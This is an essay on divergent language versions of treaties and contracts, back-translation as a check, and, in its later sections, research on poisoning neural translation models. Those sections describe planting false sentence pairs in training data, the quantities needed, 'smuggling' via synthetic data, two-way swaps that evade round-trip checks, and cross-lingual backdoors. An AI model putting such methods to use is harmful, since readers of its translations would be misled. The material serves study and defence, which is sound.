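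The judges found the French wording imperative and thought the English could bear the same meaning, especially as the drafters of 1920 had worked from a French text. But they acknowledged that the two versions were "not in total harmony". The Statute is part of the UN Charter, whose language versions are equally authentic, and the Statute contains no rule for choosing between them. So the judges applied the test in Article 33, which they considered part of customary law and therefore applicable even to states outside the Convention. They reasoned that the Statute exists so that the court can settle disputes by binding decisions. The court could not do that if a party were free to destroy the rights at issue while the case was pending, so its orders had to be binding. The judges found nothing in the drafting history against this reading. They held, by thirteen votes to two, that the United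 States had breached the order.

The judgment settled the text's meaning 81 years after it was drafted and two years after the execution. The test is also less mechanical than it looks, because much depends on how a court describes a treaty's purpose. So a negotiator can't count on a later judge to restore the meaning she thought she had agreed to.

### Comparing the versions before anyone signs

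Governments therefore try to find differences between the versions before signature. Negotiators usually settle a draft in one working language, and one side or both then translate it. Lawyers and linguists from both states compare the versions clause by clause. They check that "shall" expresses an obligation in both, that each defined term is translated the same way throughout, and that numbers, dates and cross-references match. In the United States, the State Department's procedures call for its language specialists to certify before signature that the two versions have the same meaning in all substantive respects.

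The comparison often exposes a problem in the original. To translate "until the inspection is complete", the neighbour's linguist may need to know whether an inspection is complete when the inspectors leave or when they file their report. If the delegates haven't decided, they can do so now and change both texts. The linguists may also check a draft by translating it back into its original language, but two people who can each read both versions can compare them directly, without relying on another translation.

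The process protects each government only if it sends its own reader. Two teams that used the same compromised translation system to prepare their comments could approve the same mistranslation. The signatories at Wuchale had declared their versions identical, but that declaration was only as reliable as the comparison behind it.

The parties also have to decide what happens if the texts turn out to differ. Giving both texts equal authority protects the status of both languages, but leaves any conflict to be argued later. If one text prevails, conflicts can be settled faster, but whoever reads that language best has an advantage. Britain used its power to make the English text prevail over the Chinese in the Treaty of Tianjin with China (1858). Egypt and Israel chose a third language for their 1979 peace treaty, which they signed in Arabic, Hebrew and English, with English to prevail if interpretations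 diverged.

Using a third language does not guarantee clarity. Turkey and Turkmenistan signed an investment treaty in 1992 in English and Russian, neither of which was the state language of either country. One clause, which began "provided that, if", referred to investors who had taken a dispute to the local courts. The English left it unclear whether investors had to do so before going to arbitration. In 2012 the tribunal in the *Kılıç* case relied partly on the Russian and decided that they did. Three years later another tribunal decided that this was optional.

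### Contracts

Companies face the same choice and usually settle it with a prevailing-language clause, such as "if the English and Chinese versions differ, the English version prevails". The Chinese version is then a convenience translation, which helps people read the contract but is overridden by the English in a dispute. This makes it a good target for an attacker. If a Chinese buyer's manager reads "the supplier will replace faulty parts" in his own language but the English says "may", he has signed a contract that does not oblige the supplier to replace them.

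Where the contract has no such clause, arbitrators may turn to the Principles of International Commercial Contracts, model rules from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome. Under Article 4.7, if equally authoritative versions differ, the version in which the parties originally drew up the contract is preferred. The official commentary allows exceptions, for example where a contract uses well-known standard trade terms and another language version of those terms is clearer. Because the rule is only a preference, a party can still show that both sides understood something else. Treaties have no such general preference. In contracts, the rule gives an advantage to whoever writes the first draft, and it means an attacker has more to gain from altering the original than the translation.

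National law can override the parties' choice of language. In 2013 a court in West Jakarta annulled a loan agreement between an American lender and an Indonesian borrower because it was only in English and a 2009 Indonesian statute required an Indonesian version. The borrower did not point to any mistranslation. The higher courts upheld the decision.

### The United States and Iran, June 2026

On 17 June 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a fourteen-point memorandum to end the war that had begun in February with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, said Iran had insisted on both a Persian and an English text. "If the text were only in English, we might have encountered subjective translations," he told Iranian media, in remarks published in English in New Kerala's *Iran FM Spox* (2026). He added that the Persian text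 matched the English and that Iran considered it fully valid.

Trump seems to have signed the Persian version. Iran International's *Trump signs Iran memorandum ahead of Versailles dinner in France* (2026) describes a White House video in which he does so. His signature is the clearest public sign of how Washington regarded that text. American officials otherwise played down the memorandum's wording. Before the signing, they told CNN that people "shouldn't read too much into the language of the MOU", according to Iran Herald's *Iran framework a political document*. They considered the two governments' private understandings more important.

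The parties also did not write down which version prevails. Neither the English text that a senior American official read to reporters, transcribed in Axios' *READ* (2026), nor the copy in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) contains a language clause. If the memorandum is a treaty, signature would normally make both versions authentic and equal, but it is uncertain whether the memorandum is a treaty. Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, points out in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* that verbs such as "undertake" suggest a binding agreement, while the usual closing provisions on disputes, amendment and termination are missing. Neither state has ratified the Vienna Convention, so its rules would apply only as customary international law.

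News outlets soon reported differences between the American and Iranian versions. Siasat's *Iran publishes own version of US deal exposing key changes* repeats a list from the Israeli channel i24NEWS. The table compares some items from that list with the text the official read out and with the English summary of the Persian text in China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026).

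| Point | American text, according to i24NEWS | American text as read out | Persian text, in English accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon's sovereignty | "respect" | "ensuring" | "guarantee" |
| Iran's "nuclear needs" | not mentioned | mentioned | mentioned |
| Nuclear weapons | not "procure or develop" | not "procure or develop" | not "produce or acquire" (i24NEWS); not "develop or purchase" (China Daily) |
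| Oil waivers | "petroleum products" | "petroleum products" | "petrochemical products" (i24NEWS); "petroleum products" (China Daily) |

The differences over Lebanon and nuclear needs mostly disappear when the comparison uses the text the official read out. i24NEWS may have worked from an earlier draft. On the other two points, the English accounts of the Persian differ, so the discrepancy may come from the journalists' translations. "Develop" could matter, since a state can develop a weapon without producing one, but only someone comparing the signed Persian with the signed English could say whether the two versions differ. The oil waivers caused no dispute of this kind. The licence that the US Treasury issued on 22 June covered both petrochemical and petroleum products, as Kittrie's analysis shows.

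One sentence was obscure even in English. While the United States lifted its naval blockade, ships were to move "in proportion to the numbers of pre-war traffic being restored by" Iran. *The MOU* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, suggests that this was a poor translation. The sentence most likely means that the Americans would ease the blockade as fast as Iran let ships back through the Strait of Hormuz. But i24NEWS gives the Persian as "as determined by" Iran, which would let Tehran set the pace. This discrepancy is the best candidate for a genuine language dispute, and a line-by-line comparison of the two texts should have caught it.

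Copying errors also caused confusion. *The US-Iran MOU* (Qureshi, Webster and Al Ahmadani, 2026), a set of slides from a law firm's webinar, quotes a version in which the two states "and their allies in the current war are signing" the memorandum. In NPR's copy, they declare the war over "by signing" it. The slides' wording, probably an error in transcribing the official's reading, wrongly makes Israel look like a signatory. *Read the full text of the 14-point US-Iran agreement* (Blackburn and Brezar, 2026) gives the English text that Pezeshkian released. Its point 13 differs from the other versions by leaving the ceasefire, including in Lebanon, off the list of steps that had to begin before further talks. Iran wanted the ceasefire on that list, so the omission was more likely left over from a draft than a trick by Tehran.

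The most important disputes were about substance and would have remained if both governments had read only English. Vice President JD Vance said that American and Qatari officials would oversee Iran's released funds and that the money would buy American farm products. Iran denied this, according to Stephen N R's *Why are Trump and Iran telling different stories* (2026). The English text allows the funds to go to any beneficiary that Iran's central bank names, so Vance must have been relying on something outside it. Ships were to pass through the strait without charge "for 60 days only". Iran planned to charge fees after that, while Vance expected passage to stay free, according to Xinhua's *How Iran and U.S. diverge over interpretation of their deal* (2026). On Lebanon, Qureshi and colleagues note that the White House shared Iran's reading of the ceasefire but the State Department did not,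 although both offices were reading the same language.

On 24 June Baghaei warned Washington against interpretations that "completely contradict the explicit text", Rudaw reported. The deal broke down even though that text existed in Persian. The United States resumed military action on 7 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the strait closed on 11 July, and two days later Washington said it would restore the blockade. In September Iran was still talking of reviving the memorandum, according to Dunya News' *Iran says efforts underway for revival of Islamabad memorandum with US* (2026).

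### What an agreed text cannot protect

Comparing the language versions protects the document that the parties sign, but not the weeks of talks before it, when they depend on interpreters. A distortion in those talks, such as a mistranslated offer, can still matter later because it may be in the negotiation records, which courts may consult when a treaty is unclear.

Vance spoke of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, side agreements of which some were written and some oral. Kittrie points out that even oral commitments can bind a state, but they have no Persian and English texts for a linguist to compare. Each government has only what its own people heard, perhaps through an interpreter or a mediator.

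Sometimes the parties want the wording to stay unclear. After the war of June 1967, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, which called for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has *des territoires occupés*, which most naturally means "from *the* occupied territories". Arab governments read the resolution as requiring withdrawal from all of them, and cite the French and the preamble, in which the Council calls it inadmissible to acquire territory by war. Israel relies on the English. British and American diplomats who worked on the resolution later said that they had left out "the" on purpose. The Soviet Union had tried and failed to get more definite wording. But France's delegate told the Council at the time that the French text was equally authentic and left no room for ambiguity.

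The Vienna Convention was written for treaties and gives only guidance on resolutions, but its test would be awkward here anyway. If the Council could agree only because the English was vague, a judge who reconciled the texts into one clear meaning would be imposing a bargain that some members had refused. The drafters of the 2026 memorandum seem to have wanted some vagueness too. According to Iran Herald, an American official told CNN that Trump's team had found language that let Iran "say what they need to say for their domestic politics".

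This makes it harder for a person or a machine to check two versions for tampering. A missing "the" could be a mistake, a forgery or a deliberate omission that the parties needed to reach agreement, and it looks the same on the page in each case. A linguist who finds one has to ask the negotiators before correcting it, and they may prefer not to answer in front of the other side.

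## Back-translation as a check, from 1970 to now

A negotiator who has no linguist to compare the two versions of an agreement can use back-translation. Usually, one translator translates the source text into the target language, and another, who has not seen the source text, translates it back. Anyone who reads the source language can then compare the back-translation with the original. If "We will suspend deliveries" comes back as "We will end deliveries", at least one of the translators has made a mistake, though the comparison doesn't show which.

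Researchers who run surveys in several countries adopted back-translation to check that people everywhere were answering the same questions. *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool* (Tyupa, 2011) lists psychology, marketing, educational testing and nursing among the fields that use it. It has virtually become the "gold standard" for translated health questionnaires, according to *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013). The guidelines in *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* recommend it together with committee review and pre-testing. Companies that run drug trials also commonly order back-translations of consent forms, so that ethics committees can check forms written in languages their members don't know.

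Coulthard, a medical translator, objects that back-translation lets someone who knows only one language control work that involves two. A negotiator who knows only one language has to do that anyway, so the method appeals to him for the same reason.

### What Brislin tested on Guam

The American psychologist Richard Brislin made back-translation widely known, but he did not invent it. For a survey in Laos published in 1963, a researcher who could find nobody to translate English into Lao had gone through Thai in both directions, and had revised his English when it came back changed. For *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), Brislin recruited 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam. Besides English, they spoke ten languages between them, Korean and nine Austronesian languages such as Chamorro and Palauan. The students translated six essays, an easier and a harder one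 on each of three subjects: art, child-rearing, and race and intelligence. According to Coulthard's detailed account, Brislin had also prepared a still harder set but dropped it because the students could not start on it.

Brislin used five methods to judge whether the versions were equivalent. English readers compared each original with its back-translation and marked any differences in meaning, while bilingual readers compared the original with the target text. Other readers answered questions about the content of a translation or a back-translation. In a practical test, students followed instructions in English or in their own language to assemble a picture from blue and green paper. Finally, 80 bilingual students answered a personality questionnaire in English, in Chamorro or in a mixture of the two, so that Brislin could see whether the language changed their answers.

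The English readers' comparison, which is what people now mean by back-translation, was a fair but imprecise guide. The number of errors they found correlated at 0.58 with the number the bilingual readers found. It did not correlate with how well people could answer questions about the target text (-0.02), though Brislin suspected that the questions were too easy. The bilingual readers found the fewest errors in one set of Palauan translations, but the back-translation was in poor English because the second translator had done the work badly.

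Brislin improved the questionnaire by repeating the procedure for three rounds, revising both the English and the Chamorro, which took more than 200 hours. The students then answered much the same way in either language. But trying out a draft on ten Chamorro speakers had exposed problems that back-translation had missed, and Brislin advised researchers always to include such a trial and to ask a bilingual to criticise the translation. Dept remarks in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that people who cite Brislin for the method often forget that he also described its shortcomings.

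In *Evaluating Language Translations*, Sinaiko and Brislin (1973) tested translations of a helicopter manual on Vietnamese airmen training in Virginia. Crews of three carried out a difficult twelve-step adjustment to the engine controls while American instructors scored each step.

| Instructions | Steps without error | Steps with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese, by two translators and a reviewer | 73.1% | 5.6% |
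| Vietnamese, by a freelance translator alone | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| Vietnamese, by a commercial agency | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| English original, Vietnamese crews | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| English original, American crews | 73.2% | 0.0% |

Two bilingual readers, one of them an expert in helicopter maintenance, had called the agency's version "pretty good", so a quick reading by someone who knows both languages evidently doesn't guarantee a good translation either. In a separate test, counting errors in back-translations ranked three other translations in the same order as a Vietnamese linguist did. Even so, Sinaiko and Brislin ranked back-translation below comprehension and performance tests for both confidence in the results and cost. Negotiators can't run a performance test on a promise before they sign it. The Treaty of Wuchale was tested in practice only after it was signed, when Menelik wrote to Queen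 Victoria.

### How a bad translation comes back looking good

At the start of his 1970 paper, Brislin gave three reasons why a perfect back-translation might not mean a good translation.

The back-translator may repair the text. Suppose a forger changes "suspend" to "end" in the translation of the exporter's offer, so that it means "We will end deliveries until the inspection is complete." A competent translator notices that this sounds odd, assumes that the writer meant "suspend", and writes that. The exporter sees his original sentence and approves the translation. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, proposed telling back-translators to document the text as written, without improving it, but they would have to suppress a habit that makes them good translators.

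Both translators may also treat the same two words as equivalent when they are not. Brislin's example was "amigo" and "friend", which translators routinely exchange for each other. Behr and Hanke describe a German questionnaire whose translator translated the English item "I have felt downhearted and depressed" using *depressiv*, which is closer to the clinical condition than to a low mood. The back-translation was "low and depressed", which looks fine. Alberti's "Turkish galleys" of 1594 might have come back as "Muslim galleys" in the same way.

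The third danger is a translation that follows the source text too closely. If the translator carries over English grammar or idiom word for word, a back-translator who knows English will recognise it, but a reader who knows only the target language will not understand it. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) gives an example from the free online translator Babelfish, which put "tit for tat" into Portuguese as *melharuco para o tat*, naming a bird and leaving "tat" in English, and then translated this back as "tit for tat". In a contract, a literal version of "time is of the essence" could return intact although it means little to the foreign lawyer who has to apply it.

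Back-translation also raises false alarms. Behr and Hanke cite a sound German translation of "club, society or an association" that came back as "an association, a collective or a federation". But the method exposed a real mistake when a question about campaigning for charities came back with "election campaigning" in it. Both examples come from Behr's *Assessing the use of back translation*, which compared the method with checks by native speakers and found that back-translation left many problems hidden.

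### Reviewing the target text itself

Many survey researchers concluded that someone has to examine the translated text directly. The European Social Survey uses a method called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). *Overview*, a chapter of the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), describes the steps. Two translators work independently, each writing a draft and noting anything doubtful. They then go through the drafts with a reviewer, question by question. An adjudicator approves a version, the team tests it on people like those who will answer the survey, and everyone records what they changed and why.

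Comparing two drafts shows where a sentence can be read in more than one way, and each translator can catch the other's oversights and regional habits. Mohler and colleagues add that discussing the wording aloud tends to expose problems with the level of formality that a silent reader may miss. They no longer recommend back-translation, because comparing two texts in the source language gives limited and sometimes misleading information about the translation. They also describe a 1985 survey in which Austria reused Germany's translation of a question about demonstrations instead of making its own. The translation contained an error, so researchers could not compare either country's answers with those from elsewhere.

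The experimental evidence for team review is favourable but thin. *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire* (Epstein, Osborne and colleagues, 2015) compared four French versions of a questionnaire, made with and without an expert committee and with and without back-translation, by assigning them at random to about 4,000 patients. The committee improved the result and back-translation did not. Coulthard asked two experienced translators to agree on a Portuguese questionnaire, then commissioned a back-translation of a draft. It revealed no new problems and missed many that the translators had already discussed. But when he tried a simpler procedure with other translators, one did poor work and the translation was unusable. In 2019 Behr and Hanke were still planning an experiment to compare team review with back-translation because survey researchers had so little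 data.

Team review also assumes that all the reviewers want the same text. The linguists who compare the versions of a treaty before signature do similar work, but each is there to protect one party's interests.

### Round trips through machines

People checking a machine translation usually use one system in place of the two translators. They paste its output back in and translate it back into the original language, a practice known as round-trip translation.

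Somers tested back-translation as a check in 2005, when online systems still relied heavily on dictionaries and grammar rules. He sent four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free systems and back, and scored both stages by how closely their wording matched a correct text. On BLEU, a standard measure, scores for the round trip had almost no correlation with scores for the outward translation (-0.04). Another measure gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered far too weak for choosing a system. He then compared three easy texts, including a children's story and weather forecasts, with three hard ones. The easy texts got better outward translations, but the round trips scored about the same for all six.

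When those systems could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, so the original words came back even if the translation in between was gibberish. Matching words also raised the scores, whether or not they made sense. Somers acknowledged this weakness and wanted to repeat the experiments with human judges.

Later work has been more favourable to round trips. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models, cites a 2010 study by Aiken and Park in which the quality of a round trip correlated with human ratings of the outward translation. According to *INVAR-Agri*, scores that compare meanings instead of words agree well with human ratings of a whole system, but remain weak for single sentences. That is good enough for ranking models, since scores can be averaged over many sentences. *M-GATE* and *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) both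 use round trips for this, partly because a judge then only has to compare English with English. But a negotiator needs to know whether one particular sentence is right, and the method is weakest for single sentences.

### What physicians did with it

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested back-translation with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from instructions for patients leaving an emergency department, with Google's Chinese translations. For each sentence, they said whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and how confident they were. Bilingual physicians had already judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate.

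All the physicians first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw Google's own back-translation of each sentence, and 30 saw a quality estimation system's verdict, for example that the translation kept most of the meaning. A score that rewarded confident right decisions and penalised confident wrong ones rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

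Back-translation worked better than quality estimation on the dangerous errors, however. Google had mistranslated an instruction to take two antibiotics, and 94 percent of the physicians who saw a back-translation withheld the translation, compared with 53 percent of those who saw a quality verdict. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", the figures were 91 and 37 percent. The quality estimation system had given its top verdict to two of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk. Even with a back-translation, only 31 percent of physicians rejected a mistranslated warning to avoid certain painkillers.

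Mehandru and colleagues found that quality estimation helped physicians accept good translations, while back-translation helped them reject bad ones. A delegation would probably prefer help rejecting bad translations, since a false alarm takes up an hour with a linguist, but a missed change could lose it the agreement. However, the errors in this study were accidental, not designed to go undetected by back-translation.

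Other user studies disagree about how much back-translation helps users. In a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, it made people more confident in messages they wrote for a language they didn't know, such as hotel bookings, but it didn't improve the translations. In a more recent study that *INVAR-Agri* describes, back-translation improved users' decisions more than the other aids tested and led to the least over-reliance, while explanations written by a language model led people to trust translations too much.

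### A fault that runs both ways

The exporter translates a sentence *x* with *f*, translates the result back with *g*, and checks whether *g*(*f*(*x*)) means the same as *x*. The check passes whenever *g* undoes *f*, even if *f* is wrong. For example, a code that replaces each word with an unrelated one would pass, as long as *g* used the same codebook.

Suppose a model swaps the neighbour's words for "suspend" and "end" in both directions. The exporter types "We will suspend deliveries", and the neighbour's delegate receives a sentence that means "We will end deliveries." When the exporter pastes that sentence back into the model, it translates her word for "end" as "suspend", and he sees exactly what he wrote. If he grows suspicious and tests "We will end deliveries", that also comes back unchanged, because the model translated "end" into her word for "suspend" and then reversed the swap.

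A cruder fault, such as using the neighbour's word for "end" for both English verbs, would be easier to find, because only one of the verbs could come back correctly. A negotiator therefore has reason to back-translate the sentences he fears as well as the one he wrote. If two different promises produce the same target text, he has found a problem, even if he can't read the language.

A two-way fault may not be hard to create. Developers can train one model in both directions on the same sentence pairs, including synthetic ones, so a false pairing could teach it the error both ways. If an attacker limited the swap to sentences that name the depot, tests on other material would also miss it.

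Deletions are harder to hide than swaps. If the forger has removed "until the inspection is complete", the target text contains nothing from which the model could restore it. The operator of the service could hide the deletion by storing the exporter's original sentence and returning it when he pastes in the translation. Even a model that has not been tampered with might repeat the original wording if he asks for the back-translation in the same conversation, where his sentence is still part of the input. Starting a new conversation removes that risk, but the operator could still return the stored sentence.

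### When someone else translates back

Now suppose a separate translator, who has not seen the exporter's sentence, translates the message back. He reads the neighbour's word for "end" and writes "end", so the exporter discovers the error. To prevent this, the attacker would have to corrupt the second translator or his software in the same way, or be lucky enough that two models share an error. The table shows what the exporter would see in three cases if he wrote "We will suspend deliveries", with or without the clause about the inspection.

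| Meaning of the target text | Back-translation by the faulty model | Back-translation by a separate translator |
|---|---|---|
| "We will end deliveries." | "We will suspend deliveries." | "We will end deliveries." |
| "We will end deliveries until the inspection is complete." | "We will suspend deliveries until the inspection is complete." | Either verb, depending on whether he repairs the sentence |
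| "We will suspend deliveries", in a curt form | "We will suspend deliveries." | "We will suspend deliveries." |

The reliability of the check depends on who employs the second translator. The neighbour's own translator is independent of the exporter's software, but if the neighbour planted the fault, that translator can hide it by writing "suspend" in the back-translation. Keeping the source text from him is a weak defence, because after weeks of talks about a suspension he can guess what the exporter hopes to read. If the exporter hires a translator who has not followed the talks, that translator is less able to guess and less likely to correct the sentence by accident. He should translate literally and mark anything that sounds odd. The drawback is that one more person sees the draft.

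Back-translation can hide a change in tone even when the back-translator is honest and careful. Many languages have a polite and a familiar word for "you", but modern English has only one. If the model addresses the neighbour's delegate in the familiar form, as one might speak to a child, the back-translator will still write "you", and the exporter won't see what offended the delegate. An automatic judge has the same difficulty. The judge in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* is instructed to check the level of formality, but it compares the original only with the back-translation, so it can't detect rudeness that English doesn't express.

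The exporter would learn more by asking the second translator how the sentence would sound to the delegate who receives it. To answer, the translator would have to judge the target text itself, as a survey team does in a review meeting.

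## Neural translation and poisoned training data, 2014 to 2024

Errors in early machine translations were often easy to see. The dictionary-based systems that Somers tested in 2005 fell back on translating word by word, and the statistical systems that replaced them joined short phrases, often ungrammatically. In 2014 researchers published neural networks that read a whole sentence before translating it. Systems built this way made fewer errors, but their errors appeared in well-formed sentences, so someone who knew only the target language had less reason to check the translation.

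### A greeting mistranslated in 2017

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, posted on Facebook a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic greeting that meant roughly "good morning". Facebook translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and the Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. According to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017), the bulldozer made the translation more believable, because attackers had used such vehicles before. The officers discovered the mistake while questioning him and let him go.

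The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police admitted arresting the man by mistake but would neither confirm nor deny the newspaper's other details, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

Readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) tried to explain the mistranslation. The man had used a short colloquial form, literally "may He give them a morning", which differs by one letter from "may He slaughter them" and also resembles a verb for hurting. One reader suspected that the greeting was more common in speech than in formal writing, and so might have been missing from the training data. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* (2017) notes that Facebook had announced in August that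 it was switching to neural translation, but it is not certain that the new system produced this translation.

Neural systems at the time were known to handle unfamiliar spellings badly. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 study by Belinkov and Bisk showing that typing errors, both natural and artificial, could break popular systems. Another reader of Language Log complained that the engines of the day, including Google's and Bing's, invented translations by adding, dropping or replacing a letter. A current model would probably translate the greeting correctly. But the police also acted on a fluent translation because it matched what they feared, a mistake that a better model does not prevent.

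### "Help refugees" becomes "stop refugees"

Facebook's error was accidental, but in a study first released in 2020, Xu and colleagues set out to cause a similar one. They paired German sentences about helping refugees with English translations that replaced "help" with "stop", then added the pairs to a model's training data. The trained model produced a translation saying that the EU was providing money "to stop refugees". It still translated "help" and "refugees" correctly when they appeared separately, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the fault.

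The imagined attacker knows nothing about the model and can't edit its training data directly. He can only publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them. Developers gather much of their parallel data with software that finds bilingual sites, matches up the sentences and discards pairs that look like poor translations. To test this step, Xu and colleagues put 144 altered pairs into downloaded copies of news pages from the UN refugee agency. They then ran the software behind ParaCrawl, one of the largest public collections of parallel data, with its filter on a strict setting. On average, 35.2 percent of the altered pairs passed, compared with 42.3 percent of the same pairs without the alteration. In the most successful group, 47.9 percent of the altered pairs passed. The filter rejected many pairs, but it hardly distinguished between true and false translations, because a single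 wrong word makes little difference to how well two long sentences match.

The next experiments used about 200,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks. With 16 planted pairs, the model produced "stop refugees" in more than 60 percent of test sentences. With 32, the attack succeeded at least 65 percent of the time, both for this phrase and for one that changed "immigrants" to "illegal immigrants". Xu and colleagues counted only the exact planted wording as a success.

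The model's general quality did not fall, and its scores on sentences about immigrants rose, because the planted pairs were good translations apart from one word. A developer comparing data sources by their effect on quality might therefore conclude that the poisoned source was useful.

### Why common phrases resist

In those first experiments, the training data contained no correct translations of the phrases under attack. The talks contained no examples of "help refugees", and the researchers had removed the 33 examples that mentioned immigrants. When they put correct examples back, the attack became harder, because each one made the right word more probable. With 16 correct examples of "immigrants", the attacker needed about twice as many planted pairs to keep a success rate of around 80 percent.

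The attack's success depended on the number of planted and correct examples as well as on their ratio. When the two were equal in number, the attack succeeded more often with 1,024 of each than with 16 of each. A developer who wants to protect a phrase therefore needs many more correct examples than an attacker is likely to plant.

Xu and colleagues then took the German-to-English system that had won a leading translation contest in 2019 and retrained it on 29.6 million sentence pairs, which included 6,356 correct examples of "immigrant".

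| Planted pairs | Share of training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.002% | 0.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.007% | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% |

The shares are tiny, but the number of poisoned pairs needed depended on how often the target word already appeared with a correct translation. In the smaller data set, 32 pairs were enough for a word with no correct examples, while a word with several thousand required about 2,000 for the attack to succeed half the time. Xu and colleagues estimated that planting 4,096 pairs might take dozens of web pages, which is a lot of work for a prankster but not for a government. The model's BLEU score, a measure of general translation quality, stayed within half a point of normal throughout.

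The attack also worked on the names of companies, newspapers and historical figures. Flattering additions were as easy to plant as insulting ones, and rare words were easier to plant than common ones. The Transformer, the most accurate of the three network designs tested, was also the easiest to poison, probably because it was better at learning translations, including false ones.

### Retraining on clean data

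Many users take a finished model and fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of their own texts. Xu and colleagues poisoned a model during its initial training and then fine-tuned it on clean data that included correct translations of "immigrants". The planted error's average success rate fell to 3 percent at most, and close to zero in most cases.

That is encouraging for a delegation that can retrain its own system, but the test conditions favoured the defender. The clean data set had 361,000 pairs, nearly twice as many as the poisoned one, whereas a foreign ministry might have only a few thousand relevant sentences to correct a far larger model. Where the clean data contained four or fewer correct examples, the attack failed partly because the retrained model could hardly produce the word "immigrants" at all. Earlier work on text classifiers had found that a backdoor can survive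 fine-tuning if the attacker has the model's weights and knows what the later training data will be. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) proposes a form of fine-tuning designed to remove backdoors and tests it on English–German translation, among other tasks.

Fine-tuning can also introduce an error. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the contest winner on the transcribed talks with 32 planted pairs among them, the attack succeeded nearly 80 percent of the time. Correct examples from the first training gave little protection, because fine-tuning largely overwrote what the model had learned from them. A delegation that fine-tunes its translator on years of bilingual correspondence should therefore check who wrote the translations, because the other side could have planted errors in any it supplied.

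### Poison in a single language

Anyone who reads both languages can spot a mistranslation planted in a sentence pair, because the two halves disagree. In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) described an attack that requires planting text in only one language. To make synthetic training pairs for a German-to-English model, the developer machine-translates English text into German, so an attacker can poison the English alone.

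This attack relies on a common fault in neural systems, which sometimes leave words out. Wang and colleagues had two commercial services translate a sentence containing the words "reprobate Albert Einstein" into German, French and Chinese. Five of the six translations left out the insult and otherwise read normally. If this happens while a developer is making synthetic pairs, the German half contains only "Albert Einstein" where the English half has "reprobate Albert Einstein". A model trained on such pairs learns to add the insult when it translates German sentences that don't contain it.

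In the simpler version of the attack, the researchers added insults to English sentences and used them without filtering them. In the other version, which they called smuggling, they kept only sentences from which a reverse translation had dropped the added word. With 1,024 planted sentences and a small training set, both versions succeeded in roughly half to nine tenths of test sentences about Einstein, Van Gogh and cigarettes. The simpler version made the model write "flat earth" only 2.6 percent of the time, because both words were already common in the data. Smuggling raised this to 40.1 percent.

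With five million sentence pairs and five million further English sentences, the simpler version almost stopped working, with a success rate of 0.7 percent. Smuggling still worked with the same 1,024 sentences, about 0.02 percent of the English text. The attacker also did not need the developer's reverse model, because Google Translate worked nearly as well for choosing the sentences.

As a defence, Wang and colleagues tried repeating the genuine parallel data during training so that the synthetic pairs counted for less. This gave only partial protection and lowered the BLEU score by more than two points. In the larger data set, smuggling still succeeded 43 percent of the time when the genuine pairs appeared eight times as often.

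### From a small language to a large one

Many translation systems use a single model for dozens of languages, which helps with languages that have little data because the model can also learn from related ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested whether planted errors also spread between languages. They trained a model on 98.8 million sentence pairs in English and five Asian languages, and planted errors only in the Malay–Javanese data. Then they checked translations from Indonesian into English, for which the training data included 54 million pairs, none of them poisoned.

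The errors spread to Indonesian, where the planted word appeared in up to 20 percent of test sentences, averaged over eight attacks. Malay and Indonesian spell many words the same way, and the model stores what it learns about those words in the same place. Each attack used 1,024 planted examples, well under 0.01 percent of the whole collection. That figure understates their share in practice, because they made up about a quarter of one percent of the 430,000 Malay–Javanese pairs.

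The 20 percent figure also comes from the crudest of three methods, in which the researchers labelled Indonesian–English sentences as Malay–Javanese. Language identification software could remove about half of these sentences, and they visibly damaged translation from Malay into Javanese, lowering its BLEU score from 16.0 to 11.2. The other two methods reached 13 to 14 percent with sentences that were much harder to filter out. Native speakers who rated 50 translations each into Malay and Indonesian from a model poisoned this way gave it almost the same marks as a clean one.

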